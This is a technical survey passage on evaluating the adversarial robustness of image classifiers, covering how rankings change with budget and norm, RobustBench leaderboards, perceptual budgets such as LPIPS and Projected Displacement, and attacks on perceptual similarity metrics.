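On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the top four models are within 2.6 points of each other at the reference budget, so small changes can reorder them. Model I8, in seventh place, is 6.1 points behind the sixth model and 6.9 points ahead of the eighth, so its two-place move must have happened at a budget well away from the reference.

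Some reversals are large. Under ℓ2, C19 leads C9 by 71.1% to 58.9% at the reference budget, but C9 overtakes it at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues trained C19 for ℓ∞, while Maini and colleagues trained C9 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together.

### A ranking without a chosen ε

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to avoid choosing a single budget. The index compares a defence with the defence frontier, an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best real defence in the pool.

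DOI(f) = area under f's robustness curve / area under the frontier's curve

Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. The formula has a simpler form. An image that breaks at size d(x) counts as correct at every budget below d(x), so it adds d(x)/n to the area, where n is the number of images. The area under the curve is therefore the average of d(x), and

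DOI(f) = average of d_f(x) / average of the largest d(x) that any defence in the pool achieves

This is a rescaled version of the average that Fawzi and colleagues used in 2015. Suppose there are two images and two defences.

| | d for image 1 | d for image 2 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 76% |
| Defence B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Frontier | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 100% |

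If a third defence with sizes of 0.1 and 3.0 joins the pool, the frontier's average rises to 1.95. The DOI then falls to 41% for A and 36% for B, although neither defence has changed. DOI values are therefore comparable only within one pool. Adding a defence doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones, because every defence's average is divided by the same number.

The new classifier ranks first with a DOI of 79%, but at ε = 0.3 it misclassifies one of the two images, while A and B classify both correctly. The index gives equal weight to every budget up to the frontier's limit, including budgets that may be large enough to change the true label. Someone who cares only about small perturbations could compute the areas only up to a lower ε and get a different top classifier. Each norm also has its own DOI, so the user still has to choose a norm.

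To check how many of the ranking changes persist over the whole curve, the next table compares each defence's rank by AutoAttack score at the reference budget with its rank by DOI.

| Dataset and norm | Largest change | Defences that change by five places or more |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 2 places | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 11 places | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2 places | 0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 1 place | 0 |
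| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1 place | 0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 3 places | 0 |

The two exceptions are C8, which rises from fourteenth to third, and C9, which rises from sixteenth to seventh. Both lose accuracy unusually slowly as the ℓ2 budget grows. The reference budget and the whole curve give similar rankings for the other 15 of the 17 defences that moved five places somewhere. Their large moves probably happened among close scores or near the ends of the range. But an average can hide crossings, because a defence that leads at small budgets and trails at large ones may end up with the same rank.

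Changing the norm affects the ranking of these defences much more than changing ε does. C6, by Gowal and colleagues, has the highest DOI on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but ranks fourteenth under ℓ1 and sixteenth under ℓ2. C8 ranks first under ℓ1 and sixteenth under ℓ∞.

The near-tie between I1 and I2 under ℓ∞ also disappears. I1 has a DOI of 74.1% and I2 has 65.9%, so I1 is more robust at larger ℓ∞ budgets. Under ℓ2, I2 scores much higher, with 78.2% against 41.2%.

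### The case for standard norms

Liang and colleagues object that nobody has properly justified the usual values of ε. Many budgets leave the true label unchanged, so that requirement can't determine which one to use. They recommend instead reporting the smallest damaging perturbation for each image, which also shows which images are easiest to attack. They call this more reliable than robust accuracy, but an algorithm can miss the smallest perturbation, so the estimate still depends on the attack.

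The argument for fixed norms and budgets is largely practical. PGD has to move each altered image back to the nearest permitted one, which is easy to compute for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not for most other distances. Liang and colleagues show that a general-purpose optimiser can handle some of those other distances, so testing them is harder but not impossible.

Researchers have also spent years improving attacks on the standard sets. On a widely studied CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, Croce and colleagues found that the best attack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the second best. This close agreement is reassuring, but Croce and colleagues warn that attacks may have become specialised to a few familiar networks.

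A fixed threat model lets outsiders correct a mistaken score. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points. All three figures measure accuracy under the same threat model, so the lowest replaces the others. If each team had used its own metric, nobody could have told whether the defence was weaker than reported or the later attackers had used a more permissive one.

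AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

Croce and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy tend to do better on images from other sources and on corrupted images. This gives the score some value beyond its own threat model. But more robust networks often also have higher ordinary accuracy, which could explain part of the correlation.

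They describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Whether this robustness is necessary depends on whether the attacker can make such changes.

C4's RobustBench score of 67.73% on 10,000 images at ℓ∞ 8/255 means that the network certainly got 3,227 images wrong, either before or after an attack, and classified the other 6,773 correctly under the attacks tried so far. The score also supports a comparison with another network at the same norm and budget, if the gap is too large for chance and differences in attack strength to explain. It gives no reason to expect C4 to do better than the 10.3% it achieves under ℓ1.

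### RobustBench in 2026

In May 2026, the documentation for RobustBench version 1.1.1 listed seven leaderboards. The table gives the best score on each.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% at 8/255 | 84.97% at 0.5 | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% at 8/255 | No list | 71.08% |
| ImageNet | 59.68% at 4/255 | No list | 67.55% |

The corruption lists report average accuracy on images with fog, blur, noise and similar damage. No attacker chooses the damage, so these scores aren't comparable with the worst-case scores beside them.

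Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. A public paper must describe the method, and the developers must share the trained network, at least privately. The RobustBench team then repeats the evaluation. These rules exclude some defences that may work, but they make AutoAttack's scores less likely to overstate robustness.

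In 2021 they listed ℓ0, ℓ1 and combined-norm leaderboards as possible future additions. The 2026 documentation includes none of these, and none of its entries is later than 2024. According to the documentation, though, the website includes a few more models than the software.

Small differences in rank need the same caution here as in the experiments of Scionis and colleagues. The top two ImageNet networks score 59.68% and 59.56%. If the test used 5,000 images, as in the documentation's example, that is a difference of six images.

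I2 is probably the smallest of three XCiT networks that Debenedetti and colleagues submitted, since its ℓ∞ score is so close to I1's. If so, the two models rank 21st and 22nd on the ImageNet list. A developer comparing them there would see a difference of about one point, but not that one is four times as robust as the other at the ℓ2 reference budget.

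## The same classifiers under perceptual and data-dependent budgets

Changing the ℓp norm used in a test can change how networks rank, even though all these norms weight every pixel equally. Perceptual and data-dependent metrics allow sets of perturbations with very different shapes from those of ℓp norms, so scores could change even more. Few studies have tested the same networks under both an ℓp budget and a perceptual or data-dependent one, and some that seem to have done so never set a perceptual budget.

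### A budget measured in network features

Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally let the attacker make any change that people can't perceive. Nobody can compute the set of images this allows, so they approximate it with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They call this the neural perceptual threat model.

To find the distance, LPIPS runs both images through a network such as AlexNet. At each position in a layer, the network outputs a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the features count. It then divides the layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, to stop large layers from dominating. Joining all the layers gives one long vector, φ(x), and the distance is

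d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The calculation uses five AlexNet layers, none of which outputs negative values. Two unit vectors with no negative entries are at most √2 apart, so the largest possible distance across the five layers is √10, or about 3.2. The usual budget in these experiments is 0.5. If a perturbation spread that distance evenly over all layers and positions, it would rotate each vector by about 13 degrees.

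Ordinary PGD has a simple formula for its best small step under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Under LPIPS, the best step depends on how each pixel affects the features. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) describes this with a matrix J, the derivatives of φ at the current image, and looks for the step δ that raises the classifier's loss fastest while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below a set size. The best step points along

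(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The inverse matrix favours changes that barely alter the LPIPS features. Computing it exactly would take too long, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of an iterative method. If the new image is outside the budget, the attack moves it back inside.

The other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), lets the image leave the budget temporarily but penalises it for doing so. It maximises

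L − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered image. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each round that ends outside the budget, for up to five rounds. If the final image is still too far away, LPA moves it back inside as well. LPIPS is therefore a hard limit in these tests, and the share of images that survive is a robust accuracy in the usual sense.

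### Norm-trained networks under an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, and budgets of 4/255 and 4.7 on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Trained for | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | LPIPS 0.5, PPGD | LPIPS 0.5, LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
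| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.0% | 0.5% |

The last two columns use the same threat model, so the lower score is the better estimate of robustness. For the ℓ2-trained ImageNet-100 network, at least 21.5 of the 22 points under PPGD remain only because PPGD failed to find perturbations that fool the network.

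In the human experiment, people noticed PPGD's changes at this budget about as rarely as ℓ∞ changes at 4/255, so greater visibility alone probably doesn't explain why the networks failed under LPIPS. The ℓ∞-trained ImageNet-100 network scored 55.7% under ℓ∞ but 1.5% under PPGD, so 55.7% is probably far too high as a measure of robustness to changes that people rarely notice. The match in visibility is not exact, because participants saw attacks on networks trained to resist those same attacks. PPGD images that fool an ℓ∞-trained network may be more or less visible than the ones participants saw.

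A smaller LPIPS distance doesn't make a test easier for the classifier, either. On CIFAR-10, images from four other attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring) had a mean LPIPS distance of 1.13 from the originals, measured with AlexNet. LPA was limited to less than half that distance and still fooled the ℓ∞-trained network on every image.

At a budget of 0.5, LPA leaves too little accuracy to rank networks. Even those trained against LPIPS attacks kept at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. A smaller budget separates them better. At 0.25, LPA fooled an LPIPS-trained ImageNet-100 network on 76.5% of images, compared with 98.4% at 0.5.

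The scores also depend heavily on how an attack moves an image back inside the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two methods on one LPIPS-trained network. Bisection moves the image along a straight line towards the original, while Newton's method uses the gradient of the distance to look for a permitted image nearby.

| Attack at LPIPS 0.5 | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
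|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | 4.2% | 2.4% |

With only PPGD and bisection, a researcher would have reported 45.2% for a network whose true robust accuracy is 2.4% or lower.

An attack can also compute LPIPS from the features of the network it is attacking. The distance is then different for each classifier, so the same ε permits different perturbations. The CIFAR-10 images with a mean distance of 1.13 under AlexNet had a mean distance of 0.88 under an LPIPS-trained ResNet-50. Comparing classifiers requires computing LPIPS with one fixed network, and both tables above use AlexNet.

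### DASH measures distortion without limiting it

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman et al., 2025) reports success rates close to 100% against networks from RobustBench, with better perceptual scores than several attacks designed to be hard to see. The attack has no perceptual budget, so these results don't show that robust networks fail under one.

DASH combines ten existing attacks, with the option of leaving the image unchanged. In each stage, it runs all of them on the current image and takes a weighted average of the results. The next stage starts from that average. DASH learns the weights by minimising

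1.3 × (the network's confidence in the true label) + (1 − SSIM)

It then applies the learned weights to new images. The ℓ∞ attacks in the mix have a budget of 7/255.

Nafi and colleagues describe SSIM, LPIPS and FID as measures for the perturbation budget. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two collections of images by the average and variation of their features. The table shows how the tests use each measure.

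| Measure | Role | Limits each image? |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS in PPGD and LPA | Hard limit | Yes |
| SSIM in DASH | Penalty during learning, then an average score | No |
| LPIPS in DASH | Average score, and a penalty in one variant | No |
| FID in DASH | Score for a whole collection | No |

A penalty lets the attack trade more distortion for a larger drop in confidence. FID cannot serve as a budget, because robust accuracy requires measuring the size of the change to each image, and FID can't measure that for a single image.

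Bisection strictly clips an image to an LPIPS limit, and it would work for SSIM too, since shrinking a perturbation to nothing brings SSIM to 1. This contradicts Nafi and colleagues, who say that such clipping is impossible for either metric.

An average across images can't replace a limit on each image. Suppose an attack fools the network on all 100 test images, leaving 50 with an SSIM of 0.99 and 50 with an SSIM of 0.87. Its success rate is 100% and its mean SSIM is 0.93, but only 50 of those images would count as successes if each had to meet a minimum SSIM of 0.93.

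The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues, with SSIM multiplied by 100. CW is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and AdvAD uses a diffusion model to make subtle changes.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 66.8% | 83.1 | 0.0265 |
| AutoAttack | 78.4% | 86.9 | 0.0273 |
| CW | 99.8% | 95.4 | 0.0206 |
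| DASH | 99.8% | 93.2 | 0.0161 |

CW and DASH have the same success rate, but CW's images are closer to the originals by SSIM and DASH's are closer by LPIPS, so which attack looks subtler depends on the metric. CW stops pushing an image once the network misclassifies it, while DASH keeps lowering confidence in the true label. This helps DASH survive later processing. After JPEG compression, its success rate stays at 99.8%, while CW's falls to 67.7%.

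In the DASH paper, Nafi and colleagues report a 73.2% success rate for AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. On RobustBench, at the usual budget of 8/255, AutoAttack causes errors on only 26.3% of images for the Bartoldson group's best network, so the DASH figure can't come from that budget. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for each rival attack and reported the best results, so they probably gave AutoAttack a larger budget.

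DASH's distortion grows with its success rate. Against a CIFAR-100 network, DASH with one stage succeeded on 72.9% of images, with a mean LPIPS of 0.0027. With two stages it succeeded on all of them, but mean LPIPS rose to 0.0115. Nafi and colleagues suggest that extra stages help the attack escape poor solutions, but the larger perturbations could also explain much of the gain.

DASH's formula doesn't require the final image to stay within 7/255 of the original. If each stage measures that limit from the image it receives, three stages of ℓ∞ attacks could change a pixel value by 21/255, and CW has no fixed limit. The first attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence mistakenly exceeded its limit this way. DASH doesn't claim to stay within an ℓ∞ budget, so exceeding one isn't an error, but it does mean that DASH's success rates don't contradict any RobustBench score.

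The supplement to *DASH* (CVPR 2026) gives another reason not to treat the penalty as a limit. Replacing SSIM with LPIPS in the loss raised mean LPIPS from 0.0139 to 0.0155, probably because the LPIPS values are about a quarter as large as those of 1 − SSIM, so a penalty with the same weight has less influence.

### What 8/255 means in SSIM and LPIPS

One ℓ∞ budget covers a wide range of SSIM values. In each small window of the image, SSIM multiplies a comparison of brightness by a comparison of contrast and pattern:

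SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁) × (2σ₁₂ + c₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

Here μ is the mean of the values in the window, σ² is their variance, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two images. The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose an attack moves every pixel value up or down by 8/255 in a pattern unrelated to the image. The mean stays the same, and the variance rises by (8/255)², or about 0.00098. The formula gives very different results for different parts of the image.

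| Change of 8/255 to every value | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Random pattern on a blank wall (σ₁ = 0) | 0.478 |
| Random pattern on moderate texture (σ₁ = 0.1) | 0.955 |
| Random pattern on strong texture (σ₁ = 0.2) | 0.988 |
| Same increase everywhere, starting from mid-grey | 0.998 |

SSIM penalises noise on the wall heavily and hardly registers a slight brightening, although all four changes have the same ℓ∞ size.

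LPIPS values at 8/255 come from attacks on real images. In RAID, a 2025 dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the mean LPIPS at this budget is 0.09. An August 2026 preprint reports a mean of 0.067 for attacks at this budget and 0.074 for images cropped by two pixels. An LPIPS budget of 0.07 would therefore allow the preprint's average attack but exclude its average crop, which few people would notice.

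These figures aren't on the same scale as the budget of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Their version of LPIPS omits the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root at the end. The formula in the *DASH* supplement includes the weights and leaves the result squared. Even if every weight were 1, a distance of 0.5 in the first version would be 0.25 in the second. Reporting an LPIPS budget therefore requires stating the formula and the measuring network as well as ε.

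### Projected Displacement

LPIPS depends on a trained network, which may not exist for data other than ordinary photographs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses examples of the classes to set a budget. Its measure, Projected Displacement (PD), is based on how far a perturbation moves an image towards an example of another class.

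Take an image x and an example x̃ from another class. The direction from x to x̃ is

u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂

This direction is unsafe because moving far enough along it reaches x̃ and changes the true label. The projection ⟨δ, u⟩ gives the distance that a perturbation δ moves the image along u. Movement away from x̃ counts as zero. PD divides the result by half the distance to x̃, so a value of 1 means moving halfway there. It repeats this for every example and keeps the largest value:

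PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂) ]

Consider an image with two values, (0.2, 0.2), and two examples of other classes, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0). Half the distance from the image to the first example is 0.3, and half the distance to the second is 0.4.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size | Towards the first example | Towards the second | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
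| (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three perturbations have similar ℓ2 sizes but very different PD values. The fourth has a much larger ℓ2 size than the first but the same PD value.

Under a budget of ε, δ may not move the image towards any example by more than ε times half the distance to that example. Each example therefore sets one condition with a flat boundary. The set of perturbations that meet every condition is convex, so an attack can reliably find the permitted perturbation nearest to δ. Multiplying δ by ε/PD(x, δ) takes less compute, and it works because PD grows in proportion to δ.

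An ideal PD would divide by the distance to the true class boundary in every unsafe direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ideal PD of at most 1 changes the true label. Computing the ideal PD would require knowing the true label of every possible image. This is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' result that an aligned metric is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

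The practical version uses 50 training images from each class and has no such guarantee. The label might change before the halfway point, or in a direction that none of the examples represents. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, but 50 images from each of the 999 other classes give only 49,950 unsafe directions. At least 100,578 dimensions therefore remain in which a perturbation of any size has a PD of zero, as long as the pixel values stay valid.

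*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (CVPR 2025) uses the same definitions and default settings. It illustrates them with four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. PD is 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise and 1.30 for motion blur, none of which changes the label, and 3.16 for a change that does. The ordering is sensible, but a PD limit of 1 would exclude the harmless motion blur.

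### A test on 150 corruption settings

Muthukumar and colleagues then tested whether PD separates harmless changes from label-changing ones more generally. They applied 150 corruptions (30 styles at five severity levels) to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The styles, of which their list names only 28, included noise, blur, compression, weather effects and objects covering part of the picture. For label-changing perturbations, they used the difference between two images from different classes.

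Many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the label-changing perturbations, so any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the label-changing perturbations would also exclude many of the harmless corruptions. PD and DreamSim, the learned distance for whole images, each had a limit that excluded the label-changing perturbations and kept most of the corruptions. Both were high for severe weather and digital changes, which can remove most of what identifies the object.

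PD matched DreamSim here without needing a large trained vision model or human judgements. But the test favours PD, because the label-changing perturbations replace one whole image with another, and PD measures movement towards whole images of other classes. A small edit that changes the label, like the hand-edited MNIST digits, would be a harder case. The results are also averages over images and random corruptions, whereas an attacker can search for a harmful perturbation with an unusually low PD.

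The measure has two variants that use extra information. PD-S counts only changes to the part of the image that shows the object. In one example, a corruption of the background has a PD of 1.4 but a PD-S of 0. PD-W gives more weight to changes towards similar classes, so the same ε permits fewer perturbations than under PD.

### Six ImageNet models tested again

Muthukumar and colleagues re-tested six RobustBench models for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the reference budget. They then also required each perturbation to stay within a PD limit. The figures are from the February 2025 preprint.

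| Model | ℓ∞ alone | ℓ∞ and PD | ℓ∞ and PD-S | ℓ∞ and PD-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

Every score rises, and XCiT-L12 overtakes ViT-S-ConvStem. Muthukumar and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that PD meaningfully removes unsafe perturbations. But PD only removes perturbations from the original set, so true robust accuracy could not have fallen, whichever ones it removed. Removing perturbations at random could also have raised the scores.

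The attack probably exaggerates the rise. It ran ordinary AutoAttack under ℓ∞ and then moved the result inside the PD limit. If the adjusted image no longer fooled the classifier, the classifier was counted as robust for that input, even if the permitted set contained another image that would have fooled it. XCiT-L12's 17% is therefore an upper bound, and its true score could be 4% or lower. An adaptive attack would apply both limits at every step, which is feasible because the permitted set is convex. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks often give lower, more accurate scores, and invite others to develop them.

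Their results contain evidence of missed perturbations. At the same ε, PD permits every perturbation that PD-W permits, so the true PD-W score can't be lower than the true PD score. But for ConvNeXt-L, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-S-ConvStem, the measured PD-W score is one point lower. If both tests used the same images, the PD test missed perturbations that the PD-W test found.

The size of the PD limit is also a problem. Muthukumar and colleagues write ε = 16/255 for both limits. For PD, this value (about 0.063) is far below the limit of 1 in their theorem, and it allows a perturbation to move only about 3% of the way to any example.

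However, a limit of 1 would probably have changed nothing. Suppose the values in two images differ by a on average. A perturbation of at most 16/255 per value has a PD of at most 2 × 0.063/a in the direction from one image to the other, which is below 1 when a is above about 0.125. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more than that, so nearly all the ℓ∞ perturbations would have been within the PD limit. The higher scores depend on a much stricter limit, which the theorem does not justify.

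The change in rank is also weak evidence about the two models' relative robustness. They were one point apart under ℓ∞ and four points apart under PD. The later adjustment may have stopped more perturbations from fooling XCiT-L12 than from fooling the other model. An attack that searched the PD set directly might restore the original order.

### What a fair comparison requires

To compare a uniform score with a perceptual one, researchers should attack the same network on the same images under both budgets and record the result for each image, because two scores of 50% could refer to the same half of the images or to opposite halves. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the ℓ2-trained ImageNet-100 network against five attacks based on norms, compression, warping and colour, and its accuracy under each was between 22.8% and 56.6%. It classified only 12.3% of images correctly under all five, so nearly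 half of the images it classified correctly under the most damaging attack were misclassified under at least one other.

Researchers can also use the results for each image to check one attack against another. If an LPIPS attack fools the network with an image that differs from the original by no more than 8/255 at any value, that image also counts as an ℓ∞ error. Researchers could measure every successful adversarial image under every metric and, for each original image, keep the smallest perturbation size found under each metric. This can only lower the estimated robustness curves, which brings them closer to the true ones.

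The pooled results can't replace attacks designed for each set of permitted perturbations. The gap between PPGD and LPA shows how much a weak search can raise a robustness score. Researchers could run at least two attacks that handle the perturbation limit differently, increase the number of steps until the scores stop falling, and treat any large difference between the scores as a sign that the search is incomplete.

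The curves also need a common horizontal axis, since an LPIPS budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can't be compared directly. For a claim about unnoticed changes, the axis could be the share of perturbations that people detect. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted attack success against that share, but they tested each attack on a different network, one trained to resist it. A comparison of metrics should keep the network fixed and use detection rates for the images that fooled it, since attacks with the same budget can differ in visibility.

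A PD score would need a different axis, because PD is meant to preserve the true label rather than hide the change. People would have to name the object in each altered image, and the axis would show how often their answer changed.

Either kind of human test is expensive to repeat. Benchmark designers could set budgets from one large study, then show people a sample of the images that fool each new network to check that the budgets still match human judgments.

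## Tests of the perceptual metrics themselves

LPIPS and DreamSim compute distances with neural networks, so attackers can exploit them in the same way as classifiers. Tiny changes to thousands of pixel values can together raise or lower the distance by a large amount. A metric can therefore match people's judgements on ordinary distorted images and still give badly wrong distances for adversarial ones.

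Errors in the two directions have opposite effects on a robustness score, if the perturbation in question fools the classifier.

| Error in the distance | Effect on the budget | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too large for a change people barely see | Excludes a relevant attack | Overstated |
| Too small for an obvious change | Admits an irrelevant attack | Understated |

### Both errors in LPIPS

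Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, deliberately produced both errors. They first maximised the LPIPS distance from a photograph while keeping the ℓ2 change small. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but their LPIPS distance from the originals, computed with features from the classifier VGG, was on average 3.12 times the distance between different photographs in the dataset.

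To test for the opposite error, they measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. They then moved the photograph's pixels as close as possible to those of an unrelated picture without exceeding that distance. The results looked very different from the originals, although their LPIPS distances were no greater than those of the noisy copies.

Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a very small change v, the distance is about ½vᵀHv, where H is a matrix of second derivatives. At 64 by 64 pixels, the largest eigenvalue of H was about 112 million times the smallest. The distance grows with the square of the change's length, so a change in the least sensitive direction can be over 10,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction for the same LPIPS distance.

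E-LPIPS, a repaired version of LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings, each applied equally to both images. This reduces the factor of 10,000 to about 160, with no clear loss of agreement with human judgements. The attack could still raise the distance to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, but the changes were easier to see.

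These attacks targeted LPIPS directly, which someone attacking a classifier has no reason to do. The German AI organisation appliedAI tested whether ordinary attacks on a VGG classifier also inflate LPIPS distances. As a control, it added perturbations made for other images, which rarely fooled the classifier. When LPIPS also used VGG, distances were clearly larger for the real attacks than for the control. When LPIPS used AlexNet, distances for ℓ∞ attacks were almost the same as for the control. This supports measuring distance with a different network from the one under attack.

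That precaution did not work against attacks that move brightness between pixels, which changed LPIPS distances with every network tested. The control is less convincing here, though, because a perturbation fitted to one picture's contents may be more visible on another.

### Changing which picture is closer

Researchers usually score a perceptual metric against human judgments of similarity. People see a reference image and two altered versions, and pick the version that looks closer to the reference. The metric agrees with them if it gives that version the smaller distance.

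Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 such comparisons on which all five people had made the same choice. The comparisons came from BAPPS, a dataset of distorted image patches. They altered the version closer to the reference until the metric ranked it as further away. Their PGD attack could change each value by up to about 4/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of all 12,227 comparisons on which each metric still agreed with people.

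| Metric | Agreed before attack | Share of those reversed | Still agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS did better than ℓ2 on the unaltered images but far worse under attack. DISTS did well on both, so learned distances don't have to be as fragile as LPIPS. However, changing a single pixel reversed 67% of DISTS's correct choices, compared with 18% of SSIM's.

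Attackers can sometimes fool a metric without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu combined small warps with PGD to make images that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet. The same images reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those made by DISTS.

### Adversarial training for LPIPS

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of at most 0.05 that maximized the LPIPS distance from the original image. This distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set, so an LPIPS budget of 0.5 would exclude these changes. The researchers call the changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is almost 13/255, and people often notice changes at 8/255, so many of them may be visible.

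R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on BAPPS while an attacker perturbed one of the two altered patches within an ℓp limit. Its score is the average share of people who agreed with its choice between the two patches. People often disagree on BAPPS, so a human scores only about 74%. Random choices would score 50%. The table averages the scores over six kinds of distortion.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 |
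|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS, trained with ℓ∞ attacks | 69.2% | 62.4% |

The improvement under attack is only 2.4 points. This may be because the training adjusted the weights LPIPS gives to AlexNet's features and left AlexNet itself unchanged, so the features remained as easy to manipulate as before.

The attack was probably weak as well. Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct choices with about half the budget, on comparisons where people were unanimous. A similarly strong attack should have pushed LPIPS far below 50%.

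The R-LPIPS paper also used its metric to attack classifiers. A CIFAR-10 network trained against LPIPS attacks kept 9.8% accuracy under LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks. However, R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 allows larger changes.

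### A distance with a proven limit

DreamSim is also easy to attack. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested it on NIGHTS, a set of comparisons between synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of the comparisons. Agreement fell to 46.3% when an attacker altered the reference image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a distance of 2.0. For comparison, the ℓ2 budget used as a reference for ImageNet classifiers is 3.0.

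LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The output f(x) always has length 1, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. This equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the outputs. A perturbation δ can therefore move an image at most ½‖δ‖₂² from its original, or 0.125 if δ has length 0.5.

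A similar argument protects the choice between two pictures. Let M be the difference between their distances from the reference. Perturbing the reference by δ changes M by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the two pictures' outputs, so the choice cannot change while

‖δ‖₂ < M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

If M is 0.06 and the outputs are 0.3 apart, the choice is safe up to an ℓ2 size of 0.2.

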